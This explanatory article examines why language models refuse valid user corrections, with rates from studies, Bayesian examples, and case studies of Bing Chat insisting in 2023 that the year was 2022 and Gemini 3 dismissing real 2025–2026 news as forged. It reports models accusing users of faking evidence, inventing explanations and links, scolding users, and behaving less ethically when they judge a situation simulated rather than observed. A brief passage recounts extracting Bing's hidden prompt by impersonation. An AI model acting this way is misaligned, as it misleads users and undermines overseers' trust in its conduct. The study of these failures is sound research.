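# Language models that refuse valid user corrections

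## What a valid correction is and why a model might refuse it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. People use these models through chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which make mistakes that users sometimes notice. A *valid correction* is a user's statement that the model is wrong, when it is wrong. The assistant often accepts the correction and apologises, but sometimes it defends the mistake, as Microsoft's Bing Chat did in February 2023 when it insisted that the year was 2022.

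Researchers have paid more attention to the opposite failure, *sycophancy*, which is a model's tendency to side with the user beyond what the evidence warrants. Its plainest form is *caving*, which means abandoning a correct answer because someone objects without giving a reason. Several research groups have tried to train this tendency out of models. The worry is that a model trained to resist mistaken objections will also resist valid corrections. Finding out how much this happens in practice takes two measurements.

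### Four outcomes and two rates

When a user challenges an answer, the answer is either right or wrong, and the model either keeps it or changes it.

| | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | Holds firm | Caves, if the objection came without a reason |
| First answer wrong | Refuses a valid correction | Puts the answer right, or swaps it for another wrong one |

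A model that changes its answer when a user disagrees may not adopt the user's answer. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes a test in which gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, had complete evidence for the right answer while a user insisted on a wrong one. Of 468 questions that the model had answered correctly without the insisting user, it no longer answered 67 correctly. It adopted the user's answer in only 19 of these, declined to answer in 34, gave some other wrong answer in 12, and gave no single answer in two.

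Two rates summarise the table. The *cave rate* is the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons after a challenge. The *correction rate* is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects after a challenge or new evidence. Because the rates have different denominators, a model's correction rate can be well above its cave rate without any gain in accuracy. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, then abandons 8 of those answers and corrects 8 of the 20 wrong ones after a challenge, its cave rate is 10% and its correction rate is 40%, but its accuracy is still 80%. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, uses this relation to derive a break-even rule for when challenges help.

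A model that never changes its answers has a perfect cave rate. Lee found such a model by accident. When the experiment forced OLMo-2 7B, a small open model, to reply without any reasoning, it changed none of its answers, so it scored 0% on both caving and correction. An evaluation that reported only caving would have ranked it first.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both rates on four small open models. When the model's first answer was right, a user proposed a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the right one. In another condition, the user presented the same note as their own claim, starting with "I think". The figures are averages over four sets of questions.

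| Model | Cave rate | Correction rate, reference note | Correction rate, same note as user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Models that caved more also corrected more of their wrong answers, but cave rates span 56 points and correction rates with a reference note span only 10. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B are within a point of each other on correction but 20 points apart on caving. The last column is closest to everyday use, since users mostly write corrections in their own words, and every model did worse there. Averages also hide large differences between question sets. Qwen3-8B caved on 3.9% of its correct answers to mathematical word problems and 35.9% of its correct answers in a fact-checking set. A cave rate therefore applies only to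 a particular model, set of questions and wording of the challenge. Comparisons between experiments need the same caution, because Lee's correction rate follows a bare "Are you sure?" and the rate in the table follows a note containing the answer.

### Where a model's picture of the world comes from

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, describe two sources of information that a model's answer can draw on. One is the knowledge stored during training in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make up the model. The other is the context, all the text that the model receives during a conversation. *In-context updating* is revising an answer because of information supplied during the conversation, and accepting a valid correction is one case of it.

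The first store ends at the *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which a model's training data contains nothing. This date falls well before the public first uses the model. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) gives September 2024 as the reported cutoff of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7. The gap between the cutoff and the present keeps growing for as long as people use the model.

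A model also can't be relied on to report its own cutoff correctly. In a developer forum thread, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, OpenAI explained that it added a sentence stating the cutoff for GPT-4o mini because without it the model "doesn't know the limit of its knowledge". The stated cutoff can itself be wrong. In another thread, *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, users report that GPT-5.4 gave June 2024 as its cutoff and cited hidden instructions, though one of them got news from it up to June 2025. If these reports are accurate, the model denied having a year of knowledge that it had.

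Information newer than the cutoff can reach the model only through the context, from three sources. The developer or operator can write it into the *system prompt*, the instructions placed before the conversation that the user usually does not see. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), a French-language page, reproduces one such prompt in English. The prompt gives the model's cutoff as the end of May 2026, then states that in June 2026 Anthropic suspended two other models for some weeks, and that Claude knows of this "only from this notice". A search tool, if the product has one and it is switched on, can fetch recent pages and add their text. The user can also state the news.

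All three reach the model as text, and the model can check them only with whatever tools the product provides. Models may not distinguish sharply between them. Shapira and colleagues gave four frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic a wrong answer, either as the actual output of a lookup tool or as a user's report of that output. The report swayed most of the models nearly as much as the output did.

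The date is the clearest example of information that a language model can get only from its context. A model has no internal clock. Its parameters stay fixed after training, and it computes each reply from those parameters and the text in its context, so the same calculation on the same text would run identically a day or three years later. Unless the date appears in the context, whether from the surrounding software, a search result or the user, the model can only guess it from its training data.

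Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured models' guesses at the current year in two ways. They asked models for the year directly, and they had models continue phrases such as "In 2027 there" to see at which year the verb switched from "was" to "will". In models that had finished training, both methods gave a year within one year of the end of the training data. To check whether the stated year comes from the data, they shifted every year in one model's later training examples forward by 200, and the model then gave the current year as 2223.

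Developers deal with this by inserting the date into the prompt. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reports that he sent GPT-5 only the words "current date" through OpenAI's programming interface on 15 August 2025 and got that date back. OpenAI tells developers who use GPT-5.5 to leave the date out of their prompts because the model already has it. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, a prompt gives Claude the date at the start of each conversation on the company's website and mobile apps, but updates to this prompt do not apply to the programming interface. Developers who build on Claude there have to supply the date themselves, or the model may not have it.

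Telling a model the date might not be enough either. In an experiment by van Adrichem and colleagues, a system prompt naming the current year changed the year stated by a small model trained on such prompts in 94.6% of 351 trials, but changed the year implied by the model's verb tenses in only 1.7%. When the test was repeated on nine Gemma and Qwen models, the prompt changed the year implied by the tenses in 0.3% to 53.3% of trials, and larger models did not reliably do better. So a model can report the right year when asked and still write as if it were an earlier one. The experiment did not test whether this mismatch makes a model more likely to reject a user's news.

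### Pressure, evidence and a worked example

How far a user's objection should move a model depends on what information the objection adds. *Pressure* is an objection that adds no information, such as "I don't think that's right". *Evidence* is an objection that adds some, such as a passage from a reference work. The ideal response to both follows Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds that a claim is true by how many times more likely the objection would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

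The numbers in this example are illustrative. A user tells a model that a minister has resigned. Based on its training data, the model gives the claim a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9). Users make claims like this nine times as often when they are true as when they are false, so the user's statement multiplies the odds by nine and raises the probability to 50% (odds of 1 to 1). An equally reliable news report, independent of the user, multiplies the odds by nine again and raises the probability to 90% (odds of 9 to 1).

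If the user repeats the claim more firmly instead of citing a news report, the repetition adds pressure but almost no evidence beyond the modest amount the first assertion provided. Someone who has already said that the minister resigned will probably say so again if contradicted, whether or not it is true. Because the repetition is about equally likely in both cases, the multiplier is close to one and the claim's probability stays near 50%.

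Test designers use the same distinction. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes a series of increasingly insistent messages in which a user asserts a false detail about a patient. The user first contradicts the model, then claims to have rechecked the record, and then claims to have checked it several times and to be completely certain. The claimed recheck might deserve a little weight. Later messages add only certainty, because the user is still relying on the same record.

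The starting probability matters as much as the evidence. If the model had initially assigned a 1% probability to the resignation, the user's word would have raised it to about 8%, and the independent report would then have raised it to only 45%. Although the evidence is as strong as before, a model that applied the rule exactly would still rate the minister as more likely than not to be in office.

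A correction can be valid without justifying a change of answer. Its validity depends on the facts, but Shapira and colleagues argue that whether a model *should* update depends on the support available at the time, since the model has no direct access to the facts. A true claim can come with so little support that doubt is reasonable. Refusing a user's first unsupported statement is therefore weak grounds for criticism, at least where the model says it is unsure. The grounds are much stronger if the model still refuses after several independent sources have agreed. Shapira and colleagues also caution that Bayes' rule is a standard for judging updates and does not describe what happens inside a model, whose actual probabilities nobody can directly observe.

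For this reason, recent tests vary the two kinds of objection separately. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) distinguishes two opposite failures, sycophancy and "contextual stubbornness", and tests each question under six conditions, including one where the user pushes the correct answer and one where the user pushes a wrong one. *BeliefScope* (2026) reports that a model under pressure can also move away from what the user wants. Movements in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so a small average effect does not mean that the model didn't move.

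### Four candidate causes

The recorded cases suggest four reasons why a model would refuse a valid, well-supported correction, and more than one may apply in the same conversation.

The first is stale knowledge, which in the worked example means a starting probability that is too low. Willison reports that Anthropic's prompt for Claude 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump is the current president. He says the model would otherwise deny it, because of its cutoff and what it had learned about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. However, Anthropic lists the model's training data as ending in August 2025, seven months after the inauguration. Knowledge seems to go stale somewhat before the official cutoff, perhaps because the model learns less about the last months.

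A model might also refuse a valid correction to stay consistent with its own earlier statements. Its previous replies are in the context, and if it treats them as support for its answer, it counts the same information twice, much as it would if it gave a user's claim more weight for being repeated. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Nvidia's Nemotron lost 102 correct answers and gained 18 when it was shown a wrong prior answer in the wording of a confident assistant, although it had complete evidence in both conditions. A wrong answer from an insistent user was also harmful, with a net loss of 32.9 percentage points, so the effect is not limited to the assistant's voice.

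A model may also respond as though someone were tricking or testing it, and people do try to trick models. In its prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic warns that users can add text that claims to come from Anthropic, and advises caution with it. Van Adrichem and colleagues mention adversaries who manipulate the current year to trigger hidden behaviour in a model. Suspicion lowers the multiplier. If the model thinks the user is only twice as likely to report the resignation when it has happened as when it hasn't, its probability for the resignation rises from 10% to 18% instead of to 50%. If it treats a news report as a forgery, the report doesn't change its estimate.

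The last possible cause is training against sycophancy itself. This is usually done by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on selected examples to change its behaviour. Ma and colleagues describe some work that uses examples in which the model keeps its original answer while a user disagrees. Such examples could teach a model to ask for better support, but they could also teach it to give less weight to anything a user writes, including the reference note.

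## Bing Chat insists that the year is 2022

In early February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing. It included a chat assistant, usually called Bing Chat, that ran on an OpenAI language model and could search the web. Within days, early users were posting conversations in which the assistant argued with them. In one, from 12 February, the Reddit user Curious_Evolver asked about a film, and Bing Chat ended up insisting that the year was 2022.

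### The conversation

In *Bing*, Willison (2023) transcribes most of the conversation from the user's screenshots. The user first asked where *Avatar* was showing that day. *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) reports that the user was looking for a showing in the English town of Blackpool. Bing assumed the user meant the 2009 film, so the user named the sequel, *Avatar: The Way of Water*. Bing replied that the sequel was not out yet and would be released on 16 December 2022. The film had come out on that date, eight weeks earlier.

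The user then asked for the date, and Bing correctly answered that it was 12 February 2023. The user said the film must therefore be out. Willison's transcription lacks Bing's reply, but Business Today's *Microsoft's new Bing powered by ChatGPT hates admitting its mistakes* (2023) quotes it. Bing maintained that December 2022 "is in the future" and that 12 February 2023 comes before it.

The user asked how 2022 could be in the future if the year was 2023. Bing agreed that it could not be. It then apologised for a mistake in its previous reply, changed the date to 12 February 2022, and told the user to wait about ten months for the film.

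Bing defended the new date for the rest of the conversation. It told the user to check a device or another reliable source. When the user reported that a phone showed 2023, Bing suggested that the phone had the wrong settings or a virus. When the user argued that Bing was mistaken because it was new, Bing replied that it had been around since 2009 and had access to the web, the news, the calendar and the time. It offered to show evidence that the year was 2022, but the published parts of the conversation contain none.

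When the user asked why it sounded aggressive, Bing called itself assertive and said the user was giving it no reason to believe them. The user offered to give reasons, but Bing refused. In its last reply, Bing gave the user three choices: admit the error and apologise, stop arguing, or start a new conversation "with a better attitude". The user could choose either of the first two by clicking a button.

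### One user's screenshots

The public evidence for this conversation is one person's screenshots. They spread widely after another user posted them on Twitter on 13 February, and Business Today warned that the post might be fake. Willison also considered this because the conversation looked to him like a prank. He decided that the screenshots were probably real because they resembled what other people were getting from Bing and the original poster's Reddit comment history looked ordinary.

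When Fortune showed the replies to a Microsoft spokesperson, the spokesperson did not dispute the screenshots, but said that the system might make mistakes during the preview and that feedback would help to improve it. Microsoft would have had good reason to say if the conversations were forged, so this response is some evidence that they are real, though it does not confirm it.

Other users reported similar behaviour. Silicon Republic mentions a Mastodon user who described much the same dispute about a different film. Business Today describes a Reddit user who went back to Bing with the *Avatar* question. This time Bing gave the year as 2023 but did not acknowledge its earlier mistake. It told the user, "You thought it was 2022 but it is not."

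Nobody has published a controlled reproduction that sends the same messages to the same system many times and counts the refusals. Outsiders soon lost the chance to run one because Microsoft was changing the preview daily. The screenshots are therefore decent evidence that Bing Chat could behave this way, but they don't show how often it did, especially since people share the striking conversations. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reports that 71% of users gave the AI-powered answers a thumbs up, but that figure doesn't measure how Bing handled corrections.

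### Why stale knowledge does not explain the case

Bing's knowledge cutoff easily explains its first mistake. According to its hidden instructions, its internal knowledge ended sometime in 2021. Training data from before then would describe the *Avatar* sequel only as an upcoming film.

But the model also had the correct date. It could not have learned "12 February 2023" from training data that ended in 2021, so the date must have been in its context. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) lists what the model received for each reply: the user's message, the recent conversation, the system prompt and the top search results. Microsoft has not said which of these contained the date. Once Bing stated the date in a reply, that reply became part of the conversation that the model received from then on.

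After that, the conversation contained three claims that could not all be true:

- Today is 12 February 2023.
- The film comes out on 16 December 2022.
- The film is not out yet.

Bing at first claimed that it was February 2023, that the release date of *Avatar: The Way of Water* was in December 2022, and that the film was not out yet. These claims could all be true only if February 2023 came before December 2022. When the user objected, Bing could have resolved the contradiction by admitting one mistake, that the film was not out yet. Instead, it dropped its claim that the year was 2023, which had the best support and was the easiest for the user to check.

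The order of events fits the idea that the model was staying consistent with its earlier statements, since it said that the film was not out before it said anything about the date. However, it had also stated the date before changing it. The user disputed the claim about the film, using the date as evidence. By changing the date, Bing removed the basis for the user's argument and kept its own answer. The user's wording may have made this easier, because a reply can deny the condition "if we are in 2023".

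Outdated knowledge probably still influenced which claim Bing dropped. A model with data up to 2021 may have treated February 2022 as more likely to be the current date than February 2023. Bing's claim that December 2022 was in the future also resembles the mismatch that van Adrichem and colleagues found between the year a model states and the verb tenses it uses. But those experiments used other models, and Bing went further by retracting a correct date it had already given.

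The user's report that their phone showed 2023 should have made Bing much more confident that the year was 2023. Suppose Bing gave 2023 only a 10% chance before the report, or odds of 1 to 9. Phones rarely show the wrong year, so the main reason for doubt is that the user might be joking. If a user would make such a report one time in twenty when the year was 2022, and always when it was 2023, the report multiplies the odds by 20 and raises the probability to about 69%. Bing first blamed a virus in the phone, which is a much weaker reason for doubt, and mentioned joking only two replies later.

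### The leaked system prompt

Marvin von Hagen, a student, got Bing to print its hidden instructions by posing as a developer at OpenAI. Willison reproduces the text and notes that several other people had extracted nearly the same document by other methods. The instructions refer to the assistant as Sydney, an internal codename. BGR reports that a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the rules were real and called them "part of an evolving list of controls". The leaked copy may be incomplete, since Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive on the Bing team, suggested on Twitter that the real prompt also contained example conversations.

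Besides the 2021 cutoff, the leaked text includes an instruction to search the web whenever the user wants information, regardless of what the model already knows. Following this instruction should have led Bing to current cinema listings. Willison's transcription of a different conversation includes notices that Bing was searching, while his excerpts from the *Avatar* conversation include none. Because these are only excerpts, Bing may still have searched.

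It is also possible that Bing searched and found old pages, since many articles from before December 2022 would have described the film as upcoming. Another rule told the assistant to use only facts from the search results when those results did not fully answer the question, so Bing could have followed its instructions and still given a wrong answer from an outdated page. Microsoft later acknowledged that its early evaluations indicated chat answers were more likely to contain unsupported information when users asked for details such as the precise dates of events.

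Willison half-jokingly traced Bing's strangeness to a different line in the leaked rules, which called for responses that were "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". That line might have encouraged a livelier tone, but it doesn't explain why Bing defended a wrong date. The rules contain no instructions for when a user disputes an answer.

They do mention users who try to manipulate the assistant, but only in connection with harmful content. Bing accused the user of trying to deceive it only near the end of the conversation, long after it had changed its answer about the year, so suspicion can't explain the original refusal. Suspicion better fits a later incident that Willison reports, in which someone gave Bing a link to his article about the *Avatar* conversation. Bing searched for the page and called it a fictional story with a made-up conversation and a fake date, but still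 listed Willison's site among its references.

### Whether Microsoft skipped preference training

Willison's main guess at the time was that Microsoft had skipped *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT, and relied on written instructions. In this method, people judge a model's responses, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. He based this guess on the long system prompt and on the fact that ChatGPT had been public since late November without producing anything like Bing's range of strange replies.

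The comparison with ChatGPT is suggestive, but Bing Chat also had a search engine, a different model and different instructions, any of which could have contributed. In a later post, Willison highlighted a similar theory by the writer Gwern Branwen, who proposed that OpenAI had licensed an advanced model to Microsoft without the human feedback that had gone into ChatGPT, and that Microsoft had then rushed it out to beat Google.

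In March 2023, on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi wrote that users of the Bing preview had been using "an early version of this powerful model", as GeekWire reports. This ruled out a popular guess from February that Bing ran on GPT-3.5, the older model behind ChatGPT. The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023) had based that guess on the *Avatar* mistake, but a wrong answer about a recent film is weak evidence of which model gave it, even if it reveals something about the training data.

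In April 2023, Microsoft added that it had started exploratory work with GPT-4 in the late summer of 2022. It and OpenAI had tested the model without additional safeguards, deliberately trying to produce harmful responses. Microsoft says the safeguards it then built for Bing included instructions in the system prompt and separate programs that flag harmful content. These were designed mainly to stop things like violent or hateful text, and would probably have let through a polite-looking refusal to accept the date.

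The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing a chatbot built on an unfinished GPT-4 without more training. Roach, a reporter at Digital Trends, thought the warnings were justified because Microsoft restricted the chatbot shortly after its release. "More training" could mean several things, and neither the Journal's account nor the companies' statements establish whether the February model had any training on human feedback. Parakhin wrote on 1 March that the newest version used models with such training, but he was describing an update to the chatbot.

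If Willison and Branwen were right, Bing was stubborn because it had received too little training in how to talk to people, not because it had been trained to resist pressure. There is no public evidence that Microsoft trained Bing Chat to hold firm when users objected, so the case can't be used to estimate the downsides of such training. Unless Microsoft did such training without disclosing it, the case does show that a model can refuse valid corrections without being trained to hold firm.

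### Whether the model was continuing a quarrel

One explanation is that language models are trained to continue text, and an argument is most likely to continue as an argument, so once a conversation becomes one, the model keeps writing its side regardless of the facts. Microsoft gave a similar explanation in its post on the first week, saying that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages and that very long conversations could confuse it about which question it was answering. Microsoft associated these problems with sessions of 15 or more questions. Parakhin wrote on Twitter that in long conversations the model became confused about who had said what and simply continued the pattern, so an argument would probably go on as an argument.

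The *Avatar* conversation matches this only in part. The published accounts add up to about 13 exchanges, fewer than 15, and Bing switched to the wrong year in the fifth. The user's messages were short and blunt at worst, and Bing became hostile first, so it was not reflecting the user's tone. If it was continuing a pattern, the pattern was mostly in its own replies. The explanation fits the scolding and the ultimatum well, since each reply was a little harsher than the one before, but it fits poorly with the two replies in which Bing denied that the film was out and then gave up the right date, because there was hardly any quarrel to continue by then.

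A user in India had also reported hostile replies before the preview. Fortune (2023) describes the user's November 2022 post on Microsoft's support forum, which quoted a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney as saying "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not verify the replies. Microsoft said that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature, based on earlier models, that it had begun testing in India in late 2020. It is unclear which model the user was talking to, so the post doesn't establish whether the hostility came from GPT-4 or from something else in the product.

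### Five turns per conversation

On 17 February, five days after the *Avatar* conversation, Microsoft limited chats to five turns per session and 50 per day (*The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*). A turn is one question from the user and one reply from Bing. After each session, users had to clear the conversation and start a new one, "so the model won't get confused". Microsoft said that most people found what they wanted within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Willison noticed that Bing now declined to talk about itself.

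The limit would have ended the *Avatar* conversation before the remarks about the phone, the scolding and the demand for an apology, but it would not have prevented the refusal. Bing gave the wrong answer about the film in the second turn, repeated it in the fourth, and changed the year in the fifth. A user would have received all three replies before being prompted to start a new topic.

Clearing the conversation removes both the model's earlier answer and the user's corrections. Removing the earlier answer eliminates one possible cause of the refusal, since the model can no longer stay consistent with it. But the next session starts with the same training data and instructions, so the model can make the same mistake again. A short conversation limit also leaves users less room to present evidence for a valid correction.

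Users objected to the limit, and Microsoft soon began to loosen it. The first increase was to six turns per session and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. In a statement on the increase, which both Windows Central and TipRanks quote, Microsoft said it had set the limit in response to "a handful of cases" in which long chats confused the model. Microsoft also let users choose between a more precise and a more creative style of chat. By 25 March the limits had reached 20 turns per session and 200 per day, as Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) reports.

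The whole *Avatar* conversation would have fit within 20 turns, so under a 20-turn limit, preventing another one like it depended on changes to the model or its instructions. Microsoft reportedly added a rule to the system prompt telling the assistant to end the conversation when it disagreed with the user. That rule would stop arguments even when the user was right.

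## Gemini 3 treats evidence of the year 2025 as fabricated

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, used early access to try Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before Google released it. He told the model that the year was 2025, and it did not accept this. Bing Chat had similarly insisted almost three years earlier that the year was 2022, but Gemini 3 was much more capable and Karpathy had far more evidence to offer.

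### Karpathy's test with search switched off

Karpathy described the exchange in a thread on X. The model kept finding reasons why he must be tricking it or playing an elaborate joke. He gave it articles and images from 2025, and it replied that he had made them with generative AI. It argued that real Wikipedia entries were fakes and listed the "dead giveaways". When he gave it Google Image Search results, it cited tiny details in the thumbnails as signs that an AI had produced them.

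Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. The model's training data ran only to 2024, so all its information about 2025 had come from him. With search on, it looked up the news and accepted the date. In replies quoted in an article carried by BusinessGhana, it confirmed the headlines he had shown it, including one about the delay of the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI*, and apologised for "gaslighting" him. It blamed the mistake on its internal clock, which it does not have, so this explanation was made up, as the giveaways had been.

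Like the Bing account, this one comes from one person, although Karpathy posted under his own name and had little to gain from inventing it. He thought he might have had an earlier version of the model with an outdated system prompt, so the released model may have accepted corrections more readily than the exchange suggests.

### Why more articles did not help

Karpathy's articles were evidence that the year was 2025, but showing Gemini 3 more of them did not persuade it. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the model gives a 0.1% chance that the year is 2025, and a 1% chance that a user who argues about the date is forging material. A convincing article from 2025 rules out the ordinary case, in which it is 2024 and the user is honest. That leaves an honest user in 2025 (about 0.1%) or a forger in 2024 (about 1%). The forger is ten times as likely, so the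 model should raise its estimate for 2025 to only about 9%. More articles barely change that estimate, because someone who can forge one can forge several.

Search results are stronger evidence than a user's claim because the user does not control them. If a search in 2024 would return news from 2025 only one time in a thousand, then by the same calculation, such a result raises the probability that the year is 2025 from 9% to about 99%.

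The 1% suspicion of forgery in this example is reasonable, since some users do forge things. The 0.1% starting probability for 2025 is much harder to defend. Models are usually used some time after their training cutoff, so a model whose data stops in 2024 should expect to be running in 2025 or later. If it had started with a 50% chance that the year was 2025, the same suspicion of forgery would have left it about 99% sure after the first article.

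The model made a separate error by claiming to see signs of forgery in authentic images. It could have told Karpathy that it could not check the articles because it had no search. A model that finds such signs in real thumbnails would presumably find them in any thumbnail, so they were not evidence of forgery.

### Doubt that survives a web search

Other users found that leaving search on, the easy remedy suggested by Karpathy's exchange, corrected Gemini's answers but not its reasoning. Gemini 3 writes out this reasoning before it replies, and users can open a lightly summarised version.

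In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), Jeff Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk, describes four questions he asked Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026. When he asked who leads the US Department of War, the model correctly answered Pete Hegseth. However, it had found 2026 news pages that mentioned a second Trump term, and its reasoning included the line "That screams alternate reality or satire to me." When he asked which language models were at the frontier, the reasoning classed GPT-5.2, which Kaufman was using at work, as fictional.

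He also asked about the vice president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House. In its reasoning, the model called the search results "almost certainly simulated" and concluded that someone was testing how it handled information about the future. Its prompt gave the current date as 12 February 2026, which it took as further evidence of a test. When he asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it considered whether the system clock was wrong or he wanted a forecast.

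Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, had reported similar behavior in November 2025. Gemini's prompt gave the correct date, but in its reasoning Gemini treated her newsletter as fiction set in the future and GPT-5 as nonexistent. It then returned the edits she had asked for without mentioning any of this. Another user said that in Cursor, a code editor, the model often doubted the date and sometimes its own web searches.

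In Karpathy's exchange, the suspected forger was the user, who could not have faked the search results. In Kaufman's examples, the suspected forger is a test designer, who could have written any text that reaches the model, including the search results and the date, so no amount of news can refute the suspicion.

### Accepting a correction and treating it as a hypothesis

When a user corrects the year to 2026, a model can base everything it does next on that date, or it can answer as if the year were 2026 while still assuming that it is 2024. Both may produce the same reply to a single factual question, so an experiment that measures the correction rate from final answers would count both as successes.

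Treating a claim as provisional is often right, since a valid correction can come with too little evidence to settle the matter. Gemini's reasoning is at fault because it still rated the news as probably fake after several results and a date agreed with each other. Kaufman found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but used a lot of time and computation to get there. The displayed reasoning may not fully reflect how the model arrives at an answer.

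Treating a real event as hypothetical can cause errors when a task needs information that the context doesn't supply. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user was moving a website to a new format with Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Gemini offered to add links to support some statements about a war. Every link led to a missing page, and Gemini then wrote that it had taken 2026 to be in the future. It may have made up the links because it treated the war as hypothetical and so had no real pages to look for. The ordinary Gemini app gave the same user several good links, though this may only mean that the app searched the web and the coding tool did not.

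An older thread on the same forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), shows that the error can also waste users' time. One user was looking for a fault in a company's login system, and the model kept attributing it to a wrong date on the machines. The user looked for the cause before realising that the model had the year wrong. Another user showed Gemini 2.5 a picture from a security camera and played along with its objections to the date. The model eventually accepted that the user had information from 2025, but as a message from the future, and still held that the year was 2024.

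Whether the model thinks a situation is real may also affect how carefully it acts. Researchers at Google DeepMind examined this in 2026 with three groups of staged tests. In one test, the model had to complete a clinic's patient records before an audit, found that data was missing, and had to decide whether to invent it. A second model read Gemini's full reasoning, marked the runs in which Gemini clearly thought the situation was staged, and noted what Gemini took it to be.

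Gemini acted unethically less often when it thought it was in a safety test or a trap, and more often when it took the situation for a puzzle or a simulation without real consequences. In one example from the simulation group, it reasoned, "Or I can just invent plausible dates since this is a simulation". The researchers note that they have shown an association but not a causal link. Gemini 3.1 Pro also produced relatively few examples in the simulation group.

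Gemini was right that those tests were staged, but it was wrong about Kaufman's and Blair's questions, which were real. If believing that a situation is simulated does loosen the model's standards, it could invent entries in real records that it mistakes for simulated ones because they are dated 2026. Nobody has reported such a case, and the closest example is the invented links in Antigravity.

### Stale knowledge and the examples Gemini learned from

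Gemini 3 starts from the wrong year because its knowledge is out of date. Other models with old training data accept the correct date more readily, so outdated knowledge doesn't explain why Gemini 3 sticks to the wrong year. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail* (June 2026) comes closest to explaining this. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses.

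The researchers measured what they call date confusion with 800 prompts that ask for summaries of documents dated 2026. They trained copies of Gemini 3 Flash, a sibling of Gemini 3 Pro, starting from the model as it was before supervised fine-tuning. Each copy was trained on the same 10,000 prompts with a different set of responses. The prompts came from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model that does not show date confusion. The copy trained on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro doubted dates, while those trained on the responses in Olmo's training data, or on responses from Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1, did not.

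All the copies started with the same outdated knowledge, and only the responses differed. Outdated knowledge alone therefore doesn't cause the disbelief, and what a model learns to do with that knowledge depends largely on the examples it imitates.

The researchers then mixed responses from Gemini and Olmo at random, and date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. Using Gemini's responses only for the small share of prompts that mention dates, and Olmo's for the rest, was enough to produce date confusion, while the reverse was enough to prevent it. But deleting the date prompts had almost no effect. The researchers suggest that doubting dates fits the rest of Gemini's behaviour well enough to come back without those examples. They could not tell whether the copy picks up a general character from the other responses or extends milder versions of the same behaviour.

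This result suggests a fix, since good examples about dates prevented the trait and removing the bad ones did not. A commenter on Kaufman's post had proposed something similar, teaching the model that its knowledge will be months old and that the news will look surprising. DeepMind describes its results as preliminary. They show only how the trait passes from Gemini 3.1 Pro to another model, not where Gemini first picked it up.

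Training examples can lead a model to deny things in other ways too. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) shows several leading models rebutting obvious facts and links such failures to examples in fine-tuning data. In one experiment, a keyword search of that data found several responses that declined to give technical details of the iPhone 13. Apple released the phone in 2021, and the Llama-3.1 model used in the experiment had training data up to December 2023, so the model's training cutoff can't explain the refusals.

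### Suspicion of being tested

Gemini's reasoning mentions tests and simulations so often that suspicion of being tested seems an obvious reason for it to reject evidence of the year. During a casual coding task, Blair asked the model to estimate the chance that it was being evaluated, and its answers ranged from 10% to 65%. She guessed that Google had trained it too heavily on test-like tasks with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model's better answers. The model could then have learned to expect a test everywhere.

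DeepMind's results count against that guess, because Gemini already shows date confusion after supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the same team traced most of the safety-related traits it studied to the earlier stages of training. Reinforcement learning might still contribute indirectly if a model trained with it wrote the example responses used in fine-tuning. The percentages Blair got are also weak evidence about what a model assumes when nobody asks, because asking for the chance that it is in an evaluation introduces the idea.

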